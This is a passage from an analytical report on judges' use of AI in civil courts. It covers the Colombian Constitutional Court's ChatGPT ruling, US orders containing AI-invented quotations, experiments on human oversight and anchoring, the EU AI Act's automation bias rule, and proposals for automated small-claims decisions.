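Courts have been stricter about AI use by parties and experts than by judges. Dutch judges have given little or no weight to chatbot output that a party submitted to support a claim, because it could not be verified. If the owner of the panels had offered ChatGPT's answer as proof of their lifespan, the neighbour could have made the same objection. Beekhof and de Kluiver note that in November 2025 a civil chamber of the regional court in Darmstadt, Germany, awarded a court expert a fee of €0 for a report written largely with AI. There seems to be no good reason to hold a judge's own research to a lower standard, since the parties have less opportunity to challenge it.

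The Dutch Council for the Judiciary now forbids judges and their clerks to use commercial chatbots, according to Hogeschool Leiden's *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak* (2026). They also may not use the courts' own language model, introduced in December 2025, to decide individual cases.

### A Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT about the law

In November 2022, a single mother living in extreme poverty in Cartagena, Colombia, took her autistic son's health insurer to court. She used a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to ask the court to exempt her son from fees for his care and make the insurer pay for transport to his therapy.

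A municipal court ruled in her favour in December. A labour court judge then considered the insurer's obligations, according to a guide from Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts. On 30 January 2023, he upheld the first ruling with help from ChatGPT 3.5. He asked it legal questions about autistic children's right to health and included the questions and answers in his reasons, according to a Constitutional Court bulletin reproduced by Mi Manizales del Alma (2024). He explained that he wanted to draft judgments faster, not to let ChatGPT decide.

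The Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, dated 2 August 2024. It asked whether a judge or an AI had made the decision, and whether the reasons were genuine or a product of the software's errors and biases. Its test was whether ChatGPT had replaced the judge in his judicial function.

The court found no breach of due process and left the judgment valid, because the judge had decided before he consulted ChatGPT. He had first stated his position, then identified the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and then found that the fees were a barrier to the child's care.

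It is sensible to ask whether the judge decided before consulting ChatGPT, but the order of the text in a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought. A judge who consulted ChatGPT before opening the file could write the same text. Stronger grounds for accepting the court's conclusion are that the judge's own reasons support the result without ChatGPT's answers, and that the municipal court had already reached the same result.

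The Constitutional Court was less satisfied with how the judge had used the tool. He had protected the family's privacy by not entering personal data, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. The court set out twelve principles for judges and their staff, including verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It also gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura four months to issue guidance on generative AI, and ordered it to send the ruling to every court and continue training judges. The council distributed the ruling in September 2024 with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

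As van Duin and Rietveld summarise it, the ruling permits AI for administrative work, for correcting and summarising text, and for support that does not involve interpreting the law, drafting binding texts or deciding cases, provided someone checks the results. Asking a chatbot about a child's legal right to health does not fit easily into any of these categories. The Constitutional Court upheld the judgment, but the limits it set would probably discourage another judge from doing the same.

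The insurer could read ChatGPT's answers because the judge had printed them, but only after he had ruled. It also could not count on the Constitutional Court to examine them, since that court chooses which *tutela* rulings it reviews. The court did review this ruling, 18 months after it was issued.

The Constitutional Court's review helped the child, but the mistakes it corrected had little to do with ChatGPT. The lower courts had ordered transport only for therapy, and the Constitutional Court extended this to all the journeys he needed for his treatment. It also ordered the insurer to make sure that clinics applied the exemption from fees. The gap in the transport order was already in the municipal court's ruling, and the second judge missed it. A chatbot that answers general questions about the law would not have revealed the gap, because it depended on the details of one family's case.

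### Two American rulings that skipped review

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Xavier Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued a decision in a class action by investors against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about errors in it. Grassley (2025), a letter to the judge from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists them. The decision attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, attributed quotations to judgments that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025) reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research.

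Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in Mississippi had a similar problem with a temporary restraining order, an urgent order issued before a court has fully heard a case. A teachers' federation in Jackson had brought the case (Wingate, 2025). The order misquoted state law and named people unconnected to the dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the court's record of the case.

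Both judges said the drafts had not gone through their chambers' usual review (Reuters, 2025). In Wingate's chambers, that review normally involves several lawyers, but someone filed an early draft by mistake. Neals also blamed "human error" for the release of the CorMedix decision.

These explanations defend the review process, but they make the judges' own control look weaker. Both judges signed the rulings anyway, according to The Washington Times (2025). The same accident could happen with a draft written entirely by people. But an unfinished human draft often has visible gaps, such as a missing citation, whereas a chatbot can fill those gaps with invented quotations that make the draft look finished.

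It is harder to say who decided these cases. Before explaining what had happened, both judges said the errors had not affected their overall rulings (The Washington Times, 2025). This may be true if each judge had settled on the result before a member of staff wrote the draft, but the parties could not check, because the published reasons were partly fictional. Both judges later replaced their rulings, but a judge who has already announced a result may find it hard to reconsider the case with an open mind.

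The parties found the errors, and the judges withdrew the rulings without waiting for an appeal. The CorMedix lawyers were well placed to find them because they could ask their clients what they had said and look up the cited cases. The cause was much harder to discover, since the judges explained their staff's use of AI only in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley had demanded answers. Wingate had also removed the faulty order from the record because he thought leaving it there would confuse people. This kept readers from relying on the order but made it harder for them to learn what had gone wrong.

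Both judges then changed their procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Neals prohibits clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and has added levels of review. The administrative office of the federal courts had already issued interim guidance on AI in July.

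Attaching the printed cases is probably the most useful of these measures, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. Someone still has to read the pages to catch a misquotation. More levels of review would not have stopped either ruling, since both drafts bypassed the existing review. A filing system that blocked a draft until the judge confirmed the review would address that problem more directly.

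### Did human control fail?

In *Automation as Delegation of Power*, Carnat treats documented uses of ChatGPT by judges as a reason to worry that courts are in effect delegating their power to software. She argues that language models invent things, that people tend to credit a fluent chatbot with expertise, and that these two weaknesses reinforce each other. On this view, the judge's formal decision can hide how much of it came from the machine. The Gelderland ruling fits this description fairly well, but only for three factual findings. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* concludes from that ruling that even limited use of AI can make a judgment harder to contest.

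The opposing view is that courts have always made mistakes and have procedures for correcting them. Neals wrote that withdrawing the CorMedix decision as soon as his chambers learned of the errors had avoided irreparable harm. In Colombia, a higher court openly examined a judge's use of ChatGPT, found that he had made the decision himself, and gave other judges clearer rules. On this view, critics who treat every use of a chatbot as a failure of oversight should explain how it harmed the Colombian family or its insurer.

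Correction worked in the American cases, but only on errors that a lawyer could prove by looking up a citation. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they came to light through a judge's disclosure or an obvious mistake. If a judge quietly used a chatbot's plausible answer, nobody would have a reason to investigate, and no one knows how often that happens. Better models may increase the share of problems that go unnoticed, by inventing fewer citations while still giving judges facts that the parties never discussed.

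Correcting a judge's error also costs money. CorMedix had lawyers who could check a federal judge's quotations, and the dispute was large enough to justify the work. In the hypothetical calculation for the solar panels, using 27.5 years instead of 40 changes the result by €2,500, and an appeal could easily cost the owner more than that.

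## Experiments on whether people correct the advice of AI

Experiments can measure how often people correct wrong AI advice if the researchers know which advice was wrong, whereas the known cases of judges using chatbots cannot establish how often judges do so. The results so far are mixed. Law students checking debt claims caught most of an AI system's errors, but recruiters and bankers followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. American criminal judges often departed from computer-generated risk scores, though not always for good reasons. None of these studies measured how often civil judges correct wrong drafts or figures.

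### Checking undefended debt claims

The experiment closest to civil court work comes from Los Angeles. Staff at the county's superior court review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. In these cases the creditor can win because the debtor has not responded, much as in the European order for payment. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each file against more than a dozen legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects, such as an expired time limit, that should have prevented any judgment, and that in 10% the court should have awarded less.

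The researchers worked with judges and attorneys from the court to build a program that uses a language model to help with the review. For each requirement, the program recommends an answer and shows the passage in the file that supports it. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the program. Each student reviewed 12 real cases and had up to ten minutes for each.

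Students who used the program judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it, and needed a quarter less time. The program alone would have scored about 93%. The assisted students corrected most of its wrong recommendations, but they accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

A reviewer who approved everything would also have scored 94%, because there were only 89 defects among the 1,428 checks in each group. The number of defects caught is therefore a better test of oversight than overall accuracy. The published rates imply that students with the program caught 75 of the 89 defects, while those without it caught 67. Wrong objections to valid claims fell much more, from roughly 140 to 75. Most of the improvement therefore helped creditors whose papers were in order, although debtors also benefited a little.

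The program's design probably helped. Worledge and colleagues chose quotations from the file because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice. A student who doubts the date of a debtor's last payment can click on the quotation and read the original page, which is faster than searching all 55 pages. The students' confidence in their answers hardly changed, whereas the judges in the A.I.A.Co. survey became more confident when they saw an explanation.

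An earlier experiment also supports using tools that direct readers back to the document. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, AI summaries or no help. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Both experiments used students. In the Los Angeles task, a reviewer could find the answers in the file, whereas a judge who must decide what a cold flat is worth cannot look up the answer.

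### What judges asked a chatbot to do

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, to three groups. One group of 1,197 received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Judges used it in their real work, which included civil and criminal cases.

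Courts with more trained users resolved more cases. A district with the median share of such judges, about 20%, resolved roughly 1,850 (6.3%) more cases a year than a district with none, and the rate of appeals did not rise. A language model compared judgments written before and after the training. It chose the later one 59% of the time for judges with the chatbot and specific training, and 42% of the time for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about as often as with each other.

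This is good evidence that a chatbot can help an overloaded court without an obvious fall in quality, but weaker evidence that judges corrected the chatbot. Parties may not appeal against an error they have not noticed, and Mehmood and colleagues could not yet see how often higher courts reversed the judgments. A judgment can also be clear and well argued but rest on a fact that the chatbot got wrong.

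The chat logs show more directly how far judges made the decision themselves. In nearly 60% of their prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had apparently settled the result and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input from them. European rules are meant to prevent or at least control this last kind of request. But the logs end with the chatbot's answer, so they cannot show whether the judge checked it, rewrote it or pasted it into a judgment.

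### Overseers who received discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers protect people from biased software. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

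A group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among users of the fair program, while the generic program led its users to discriminate against women and Italians. The software's bias affected applicants even though a human made every choice.

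The researchers had warned users of the generic program that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed a plus or minus for each characteristic, so a user could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man. This experiment gives some reason to doubt that a warning and a visible explanation would be enough to make a judge object if a court program deducted points for a tenant's nationality.

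However, even when the program rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not obeying it blindly. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy innovation unit, reported that participants had largely ignored the AI. A year later, EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they had been just as likely to follow the unfair program as the fair one. The two accounts are compatible, because the advice had a modest influence whether it was fair or not.

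There are reasons to expect judges to do better than these participants. The generic program predicted more accurately, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A judge, however, has a legal duty to be impartial and must give reasons to both parties. The experiment would need to be repeated with judges to test whether they do better.

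### Judges who departed from risk scores

Courts in the United States have given judges computer-generated advice for years, mostly in criminal cases. The programs estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Most are much simpler than current AI and add up points for factors such as age and criminal record.

In the first randomised field trial, covering 1,891 cases, judges received scores from the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and decided the others without them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate than those made without the scores. The judges would probably have made many of the same decisions anyway, so the 70% is a poor measure of reliance.

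Scores had more influence in Virginia, where higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Judges still used their discretion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts that they were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. Critics of decision support fear the opposite, that judges will gradually defer to it more.

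Departing from the advice is useful only if the judge has relevant information that the program lacks. In Virginia, departures from the advice were linked to longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that some departures reflected prejudice. In a study of 62 judges who set bail, some did better than the algorithm and seemed to make good use of details such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

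Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not show judges relying too heavily on such tools. This seriously challenges the assumption that judges will approve whatever appears on the screen. But the finding may not carry over to civil drafts. Rejecting a complete draft judgment takes more work than ignoring a risk score, because the judge has to write another judgment instead of making the same short order as before. The risks to the judge also differ, because a released defendant who commits a crime may be in the news, whereas hardly anyone will hear that a tenant paid €400 too much.

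The design of an experiment can also affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how much a judge responds to a score as depending partly on that design. A judge who sees scores in only some cases may treat them differently from a judge who sees one in every file.

### How a suggested figure can change an award

Anchoring is a particular concern for civil courts. This is the tendency to stay close to a number seen before making an estimate, even if the number is irrelevant. In a well-known demonstration, people saw a number from a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% in one group and 45% in another that had seen a higher number.

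Judges are also susceptible to anchoring. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, cites a study in which it influenced the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* describes another in which judges who learned of an award made on a television court show gave 700% more compensation. That second-hand figure may be an extreme case, since the strength of anchoring in legal decisions varies with circumstances, including time. Rosbach et al. (2026) found that pathologists' estimates moved towards an AI suggestion, and more so under time pressure, while experienced pathologists relied on it less.

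Suppose a leaking pipe closes a café for two weeks and the owner sues the plumber for lost profit. The café's records are poor, so the judge has to estimate the loss. One judge working alone would award €6,000 and another €10,000. A program now shows both of them a figure of €4,000, and each moves 40% of the way towards it, a proportion invented for this example:

- The first judge awards €6,000 − 0.4 × €2,000 = €5,200.
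- The second judge awards €10,000 − 0.4 × €6,000 = €7,600.

The gap between the two judges' awards has shrunk from €4,000 to €2,400, which a justice ministry could present as greater consistency. But their average award has also fallen, from €8,000 to €6,400. An audit would show that both judges departed from the program's figure, yet that figure cost the café owner €800 before one judge and €2,400 before the other.

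Moving towards a suggestion can also be sensible. If €8,000 was a fair estimate and the program had shown that figure, the same tendency would have produced awards of €6,800 and €9,200, both closer to the fair amount. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions the term partly because a program's estimate, unlike a number from a wheel, may contain information. Civil judges also face anchors without software, because the claimant names a sum at the start. A well-tested program could pull the judge back from an inflated claim. The danger is greatest when nobody has tested the figure and the judge has little else to go on.

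### Why awareness may not be enough

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will achieve much if providers only display a notice. A judge who knows about automation bias can still miss an error when tired.

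The rule also places the duty on the provider, which has less control over automation bias than the court or justice ministry using the system. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but research also links automation bias to workload, tiredness, training and accountability, most of which the court or ministry controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the deployer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers as including measures against automation bias. They also argue that a provider's measures must work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Both readings are plausible, but the text does not state either.

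Enforcement would be difficult. If the second judge in the café case awards €7,600, that judgment alone would not prove that the program influenced the amount. Showing a bias usually requires many decisions or an experiment, and recreating a court's working conditions for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect parties to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions the judge received and the time stamps on the decisions. A judge who approved 40 drafts in 20 minutes would look careless, but the expert still could not say which drafts the judge would have changed.

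A deeper difficulty in court is that proving a judge wrongly followed a program requires knowing the right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a legal decision can only be tested by another legal procedure. This difficulty applies to the café's lost profit, but it is less of an obstacle in the Los Angeles debt cases, where three trained reviewers could usually agree on whether a file proved the date of the last payment. Courts could measure automation bias fairly well for facts of that kind, even if they can't for sums that a judge sets by discretion.

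Overseers can also overcorrect. A judge who has heard many warnings about AI may reject good advice, which harms the party it favoured. The AI Act names only the tendency to trust software too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a preference for human autonomy, even if it means some human error. Many people would accept that preference in a court, but it can lead to worse decisions. In the experiment with recruiters and bankers, most participants would have earned more by following the advice every time.

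### The charge that oversight excuses bad tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green argued more broadly that people generally cannot do what oversight policies require of them. He argued that the policies then make matters worse, because they give governments a reason to adopt flawed tools and a person to blame when the tools fail. A ministry could defend buying an unreliable drafting program, for example, by telling parliament that a judge would check every draft. Koulu's fear of an "empty procedural shell" is similar, but Green also proposed an alternative. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

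The discrimination experiment supports Green, because human choice made biased software look supervised without removing the bias. The Los Angeles experiment counts against the claim that people cannot oversee software at all, because the students, who had a defined list of questions and quick access to the evidence, corrected most of the program's errors. However, that program was already accurate, and no group received a deliberately bad version, so the experiment does not show how well the students would have corrected the kind of tool that worries Green.

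Green's demand for evidence before adoption is justified even if human oversight works for some tasks and fails for others, because a ministry cannot then assume that it will work for a new one. The AI Act requires public bodies to describe their oversight before they first use a high-risk system, but not to show by experiment that it catches errors.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

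One proposal is that judges decide before they see the software's output. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel advises fellow judges to review the record and work through the hard questions before turning to AI, partly because a chatbot tends to build on whatever conclusion the question implies. This advice is based on experience and opinion rather than experiments.

None of the studies described here made people record a decision before they saw the advice. The recruiters and bankers came closest, because they stated which characteristics mattered to them before they saw the program's ratings. The program still influenced their choices, but they had not yet chosen an applicant when they saw the ratings.

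Having judges record their own assessment before seeing the program's has a practical advantage even if it does not prevent anchoring. If the second judge in the café case had recorded €10,000 before seeing the program's €4,000, the move to €7,600 would be visible, and the judge would have to consider what in the file justified it. This order works best for sums and assessments of evidence. When the task is to find a date in 55 pages, it would waste the time the software is supposed to save, and a link to the right page is probably the better safeguard.

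Courts could also require judges to give reasons for agreeing with a proposal, not only for departing from it. If only departures need reasons, agreeing is easier. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability among the factors that affect automation bias, which gives this idea some support, but none of these experiments compared the two rules. The reasons would have to refer to something in the case file, because otherwise a judge could ask the same program to justify its own proposal.

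Training has the best evidence from judges, but that evidence covers how they used the tool, not whether they caught its errors. In Pakistan, judges with specific training sent about 212 more prompts than judges without the chatbot, while those who had only the general course sent 25 more. The judges with specific training used the chatbot more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, proposes using the AI Act's rules on staff knowledge to teach courts about over-reliance. Her questionnaire could help a court plan such training, but the court would still need to test whether the training worked.

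More time and a clear checklist may help as much as any feature of the software. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment on the grounds that the researchers examined, although six had major defects. Students without AI reviewed 11 files with such defects and rejected 8. They were beginners, but they had a list of questions and up to ten minutes for each file instead of about four.

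Audits of departure rates cost little, and Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias. A sudden fall in departures could mean that judges had stopped checking. But the American trial and the café example show that the rate can mislead, because judges can agree with advice that did not influence them and depart from a figure that did. A better audit would give judges practice files containing known errors and count how many they caught. It would also avoid inspecting how a judge decided a real case. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement this way could be the gold standard, though they expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

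Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of undefended debt claims with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether reviewers become more careless as they get used to the program. In a contested case, the parties might catch errors that the judge misses, or a fluent draft might make the judge less attentive to the losing side's argument. None of the experiments described here measured either effect, or how much a proposed sum changes what a civil judge awards.

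## Proposals to let AI decide small civil claims, with a judge on appeal

The rules for judges in Italy, Spain and England all require a judge to review what the software produces before it affects the parties. The most direct challenge to these rules is a proposal to let software issue binding decisions in small claims. A judge would see the case only if a party appealed, much like the later review that the White Paper allowed for some high-risk AI. Supporters think this would bring prompt decisions in disputes that courts now handle slowly or never see. Their case is good for debts that the debtor admits, but much weaker for disputes about what happened or what is fair.

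### The Estonian "robot judge"

The best-known example, an Estonian system for deciding small claims, never existed. In March 2019, Wired's *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court?* described how Ott Velsberg, Estonia's chief data officer, was bringing AI into government services. According to Legal Cheek's summary of the part about courts, *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, justice officials had asked Velsberg to design a system that would analyse the documents in claims of less than €7,000 and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. The project was reportedly at an early stage.

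The story grew as others repeated it. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* said the ministry had already "developed and piloted" the software. In February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice's statement *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* called the Wired article misleading and denied that anyone in the Estonian public sector had such a project or even the ambition to develop one.

The story may have come from a plan described in the same statement. The ministry intended to automate the order for payment, the fast procedure for undisputed debts, and thought the procedure could one day run autonomously.

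### What Estonia automated

Estonia has had a semi-automatic order for payment procedure since 2006, according to *AI Systems’ Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (Härmand, 2023). In 2022 one department of one courthouse handled all the applications, which made up about half of the country's civil cases. Software tracked the deadlines and generated and sent every document, none of which needed a signature. Court officials ran the procedure and checked some details by hand, such as the debtor's address. The AI Justice Atlas (2026), a survey from the University of Oxford, describes computer-generated orders that go out automatically in claims of up to €8,000, based on what the parties have supplied.

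Automating the payment order procedure takes no artificial judgment, because the procedure involves hardly any judgment. As Kalamees, Sein and Saare (2025) explain in *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*, a University of Tartu study, the court does not examine whether the claim is justified. Suppose a customer has not paid for a €600 sofa, and the furniture shop claims €750, including a €150 late fee set by its standard terms. If the customer does not object, the court orders payment of the full €750 without checking whether the fee is lawful.

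EU consumer law makes that a problem, because unfair standard terms do not bind consumers and the CJEU requires that a court be able to examine them on its own initiative at some stage, whether before the order, during enforcement or in bankruptcy proceedings. Kalamees and colleagues add that a judge, not just a judicial assistant, must be able to do this at least once. The check can wait until the consumer objects, but only if objecting is easy. In their view, Estonia fails this test because consumers get too little time to object and the objection form suggests that they need to give legal reasons. The CJEU has also ruled that a heavy caseload does not excuse a court from deciding whether a term is unfair.

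These judgments limit automation however good the software is. Even if a program calculated the shop's claim perfectly, the procedure would be unlawful if the customer had no realistic way to bring the late fee before a judge. A state could still let software issue the order, provided that the customer had plenty of time to object and could do so by ticking a box, and that a judge then examined the contract.

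In November 2023, Estonia's Supreme Court held that lenders must prove responsible lending even in the order for payment, the country's most automated civil procedure, and that the court must check this on its own initiative. Payment order cases fell by 34% in 2025, according to *Õigus- ja kohtusüsteemi areng* (Kõve, 2026), the Chief Justice's annual speech to Estonian judges. Consumer credit claims had moved into ordinary proceedings, where they made up 34% of the cases. The payment order procedure apparently lost much of its work because the law now required a check that it was designed to leave out.

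Kalamees and colleagues compared four other countries, Germany, Spain, Finland and Austria, and found that none used AI to decide applications for payment orders. In Austria, where the procedure is compulsory for claims of up to €75,000, a person looks at each application. In Spain the court's legal officer passes consumer contracts to a judge, who checks them for unfair terms.

### Proposals since 2025 and an AI arbitrator

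Jurists have continued to discuss the idea since the Estonian denial. In January 2025 the Lithuanian jurist Vytautas Mizaras discussed an autonomous "E-Judge" at a seminar of the European Court of Human Rights. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* considers the suggestion that such a judge might one day resolve small, repetitive cases with clear outcomes and little dispute about evidence. The argument is that the European Convention on Human Rights is a "living instrument", which the court interprets in the light of changes in society, so its current interpretation of a fair trial could change.

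An overview by Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, lists a "robot judge" among the possible uses of AI in court. It would decide straightforward cases automatically, leaving judges more time for complex ones. The overview does not describe a working system. If a court adopted one, it would probably count as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. It assesses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it is issued, and both sides must agree to use the system. The association kept human approval even though it had more freedom than any court. Unlike a tenant sued by a landlord, who has no choice of court, a builder and a client who dislike the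 software can choose another arbitrator.

The human check may be partly a legal precaution, because a national court could refuse to enforce an award that no person had made. It could also become a formality, because an arbitrator paid a low fee to review a finished draft has little reason to spend a day on the file.

### Delay, inconsistency and the safety of an appeal

Supporters of automation point to backlogs and delays in the courts. Germany had more than 900,000 open cases, according to judges' association figures cited in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in the legal system*. In Estonia, a contested claim took 385 days on average in 2025, more than twice as long as ten years earlier. Ayisha Piotti, quoted in the ETH Board's *How should AI be used in the justice system?*, says an imperfect decision now may be better than waiting forever for a perfect one.

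The strongest argument for automation, especially for small sums, is that it could decide claims people would otherwise abandon. In the invented rent case, the landlord and the tenant of the cold flat are arguing over at most €1,200. If a lawyer would cost either of them €1,000 and a decision would take a year, it makes sense to give up. The fair comparison for a program's decision is then with no decision, which usually favours whoever is holding the money.

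Delay in the courts does not mean that software must decide cases, and Piotti also wants to keep humans in the loop. Kõve compares Estonia, which has one judge for every 5,200 people, with Ireland, which has one for every 28,000. Irish judges mostly write their own decisions and work in shabbier buildings with older equipment, yet they get through cases faster, which Kõve admits to finding somewhat embarrassing. The comparison casts doubt on the idea that technology will cure delay. Simpler hearings and shorter judgments might therefore do as much for the landlord and tenant as an AI judge would, though courts have long tried to simplify their procedures without removing the backlog.

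Supporters also repeat the complaint behind A.I.A.Co., that human judges are inconsistent, and expect a single program to treat similar cases alike. But the program would also repeat its errors in every similar case. If it gave too little weight to electric heaters, tenants across the country would lose because of the same mistake, whereas one judge's mistake now affects only that judge's cases. Uniformity can also become a goal in itself. China's courts have software that warns judges when a ruling departs from earlier ones, and *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* criticises the pressure this puts on judges to conform.

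A more radical claim is that it should not matter who or what decides, as long as the decisions are good. The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a contest between software and human judges in writing persuasive opinions. If the software regularly won, he argues, we should in principle accept it as a judge. The British writer Richard Susskind considers it a fallacy that a machine must reason like a lawyer to do a lawyer's work, and remarks that "patients do not want neurosurgeons; they want health".

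The comparison with medicine only partly holds. A patient who recovers gets what she wanted and leaves nobody else worse off, but in a civil case one side loses, and the court has to give the loser a reason to comply beyond the threat of a bailiff. Volokh's contest also has a weakness. A persuasive opinion can rest on a false account of the facts, so the contest's judges would have to know what really happened in the flat.

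Finally, supporters say that an appeal to a human keeps the system under control. How far this is true depends on who appeals. Estonia's appeal courts reviewed only 5% of the civil cases that the county courts decided in 2025, and a civil appeal took 243 days on average. Many of the other cases were uncontested, so the figure does not mean that 95% of losing parties were discouraged from appealing. Still, unless people appealed far more often against software than against judges, the software's decision would nearly always be final.

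If they appealed more often, much of the saving would be lost. An appeal judge who heard the rent case afresh would do all the work the software was supposed to spare the court. A judge who only looked for obvious mistakes would save time, but then no person would have decided whether to believe the landlord's repair invoice. Either way, the judge would see the program's figure first, which is the order most likely to produce anchoring. David Engstrom, a Stanford expert on digital government, told Wired that the American guarantee of due process might limit fully automated decisions even with a human appeal. He was speaking of government agencies, but the concern applies more strongly to courts.

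### Models and judges on the same legal problems

Supporters can now cite tests of how well models apply the law. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. They tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, but failed.

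Their *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a car accident claim in which 61 federal judges had earlier had to choose which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every run, while the judges reached it 52% of the time.

The result is impressive for the model and embarrassing for the judges, but its implications for small claims are less clear. In some versions of the problem the law was a flexible standard, so a judge who gave the "wrong" answer may have been using discretion that the standard allowed. Whether the model's strictness is preferable depends on the case. GPT-5 would be a good choice for a landlord and a tenant who want to know which rule governs their lease, but its indifference to the parties' circumstances is no longer an advantage when the rule tells the court to do what is fair in those circumstances.

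Both experiments also supplied the facts in advance. The hard part of a small claim is often finding out what happened, and neither study shows whether a model can tell if a repair invoice is honest. The evidence is better for simple document checks. In the Los Angeles debt experiment, the program alone would have been almost as accurate as the students who used it.

### The case for a human judge

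The simplest objection to proposals for AI judges is constitutional. Lithuania's constitution reserves the administration of justice to judges, and Germany's reserves judicial power to them. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports the German justice ministry's conclusion that a human must always make the final decision and personally account for it. *The fully automated court decision is an illusion* explains that the German constitution entrusts binding decisions to particular natural persons, who need social skills as well as legal knowledge and must be able to assess how a decision will affect people.

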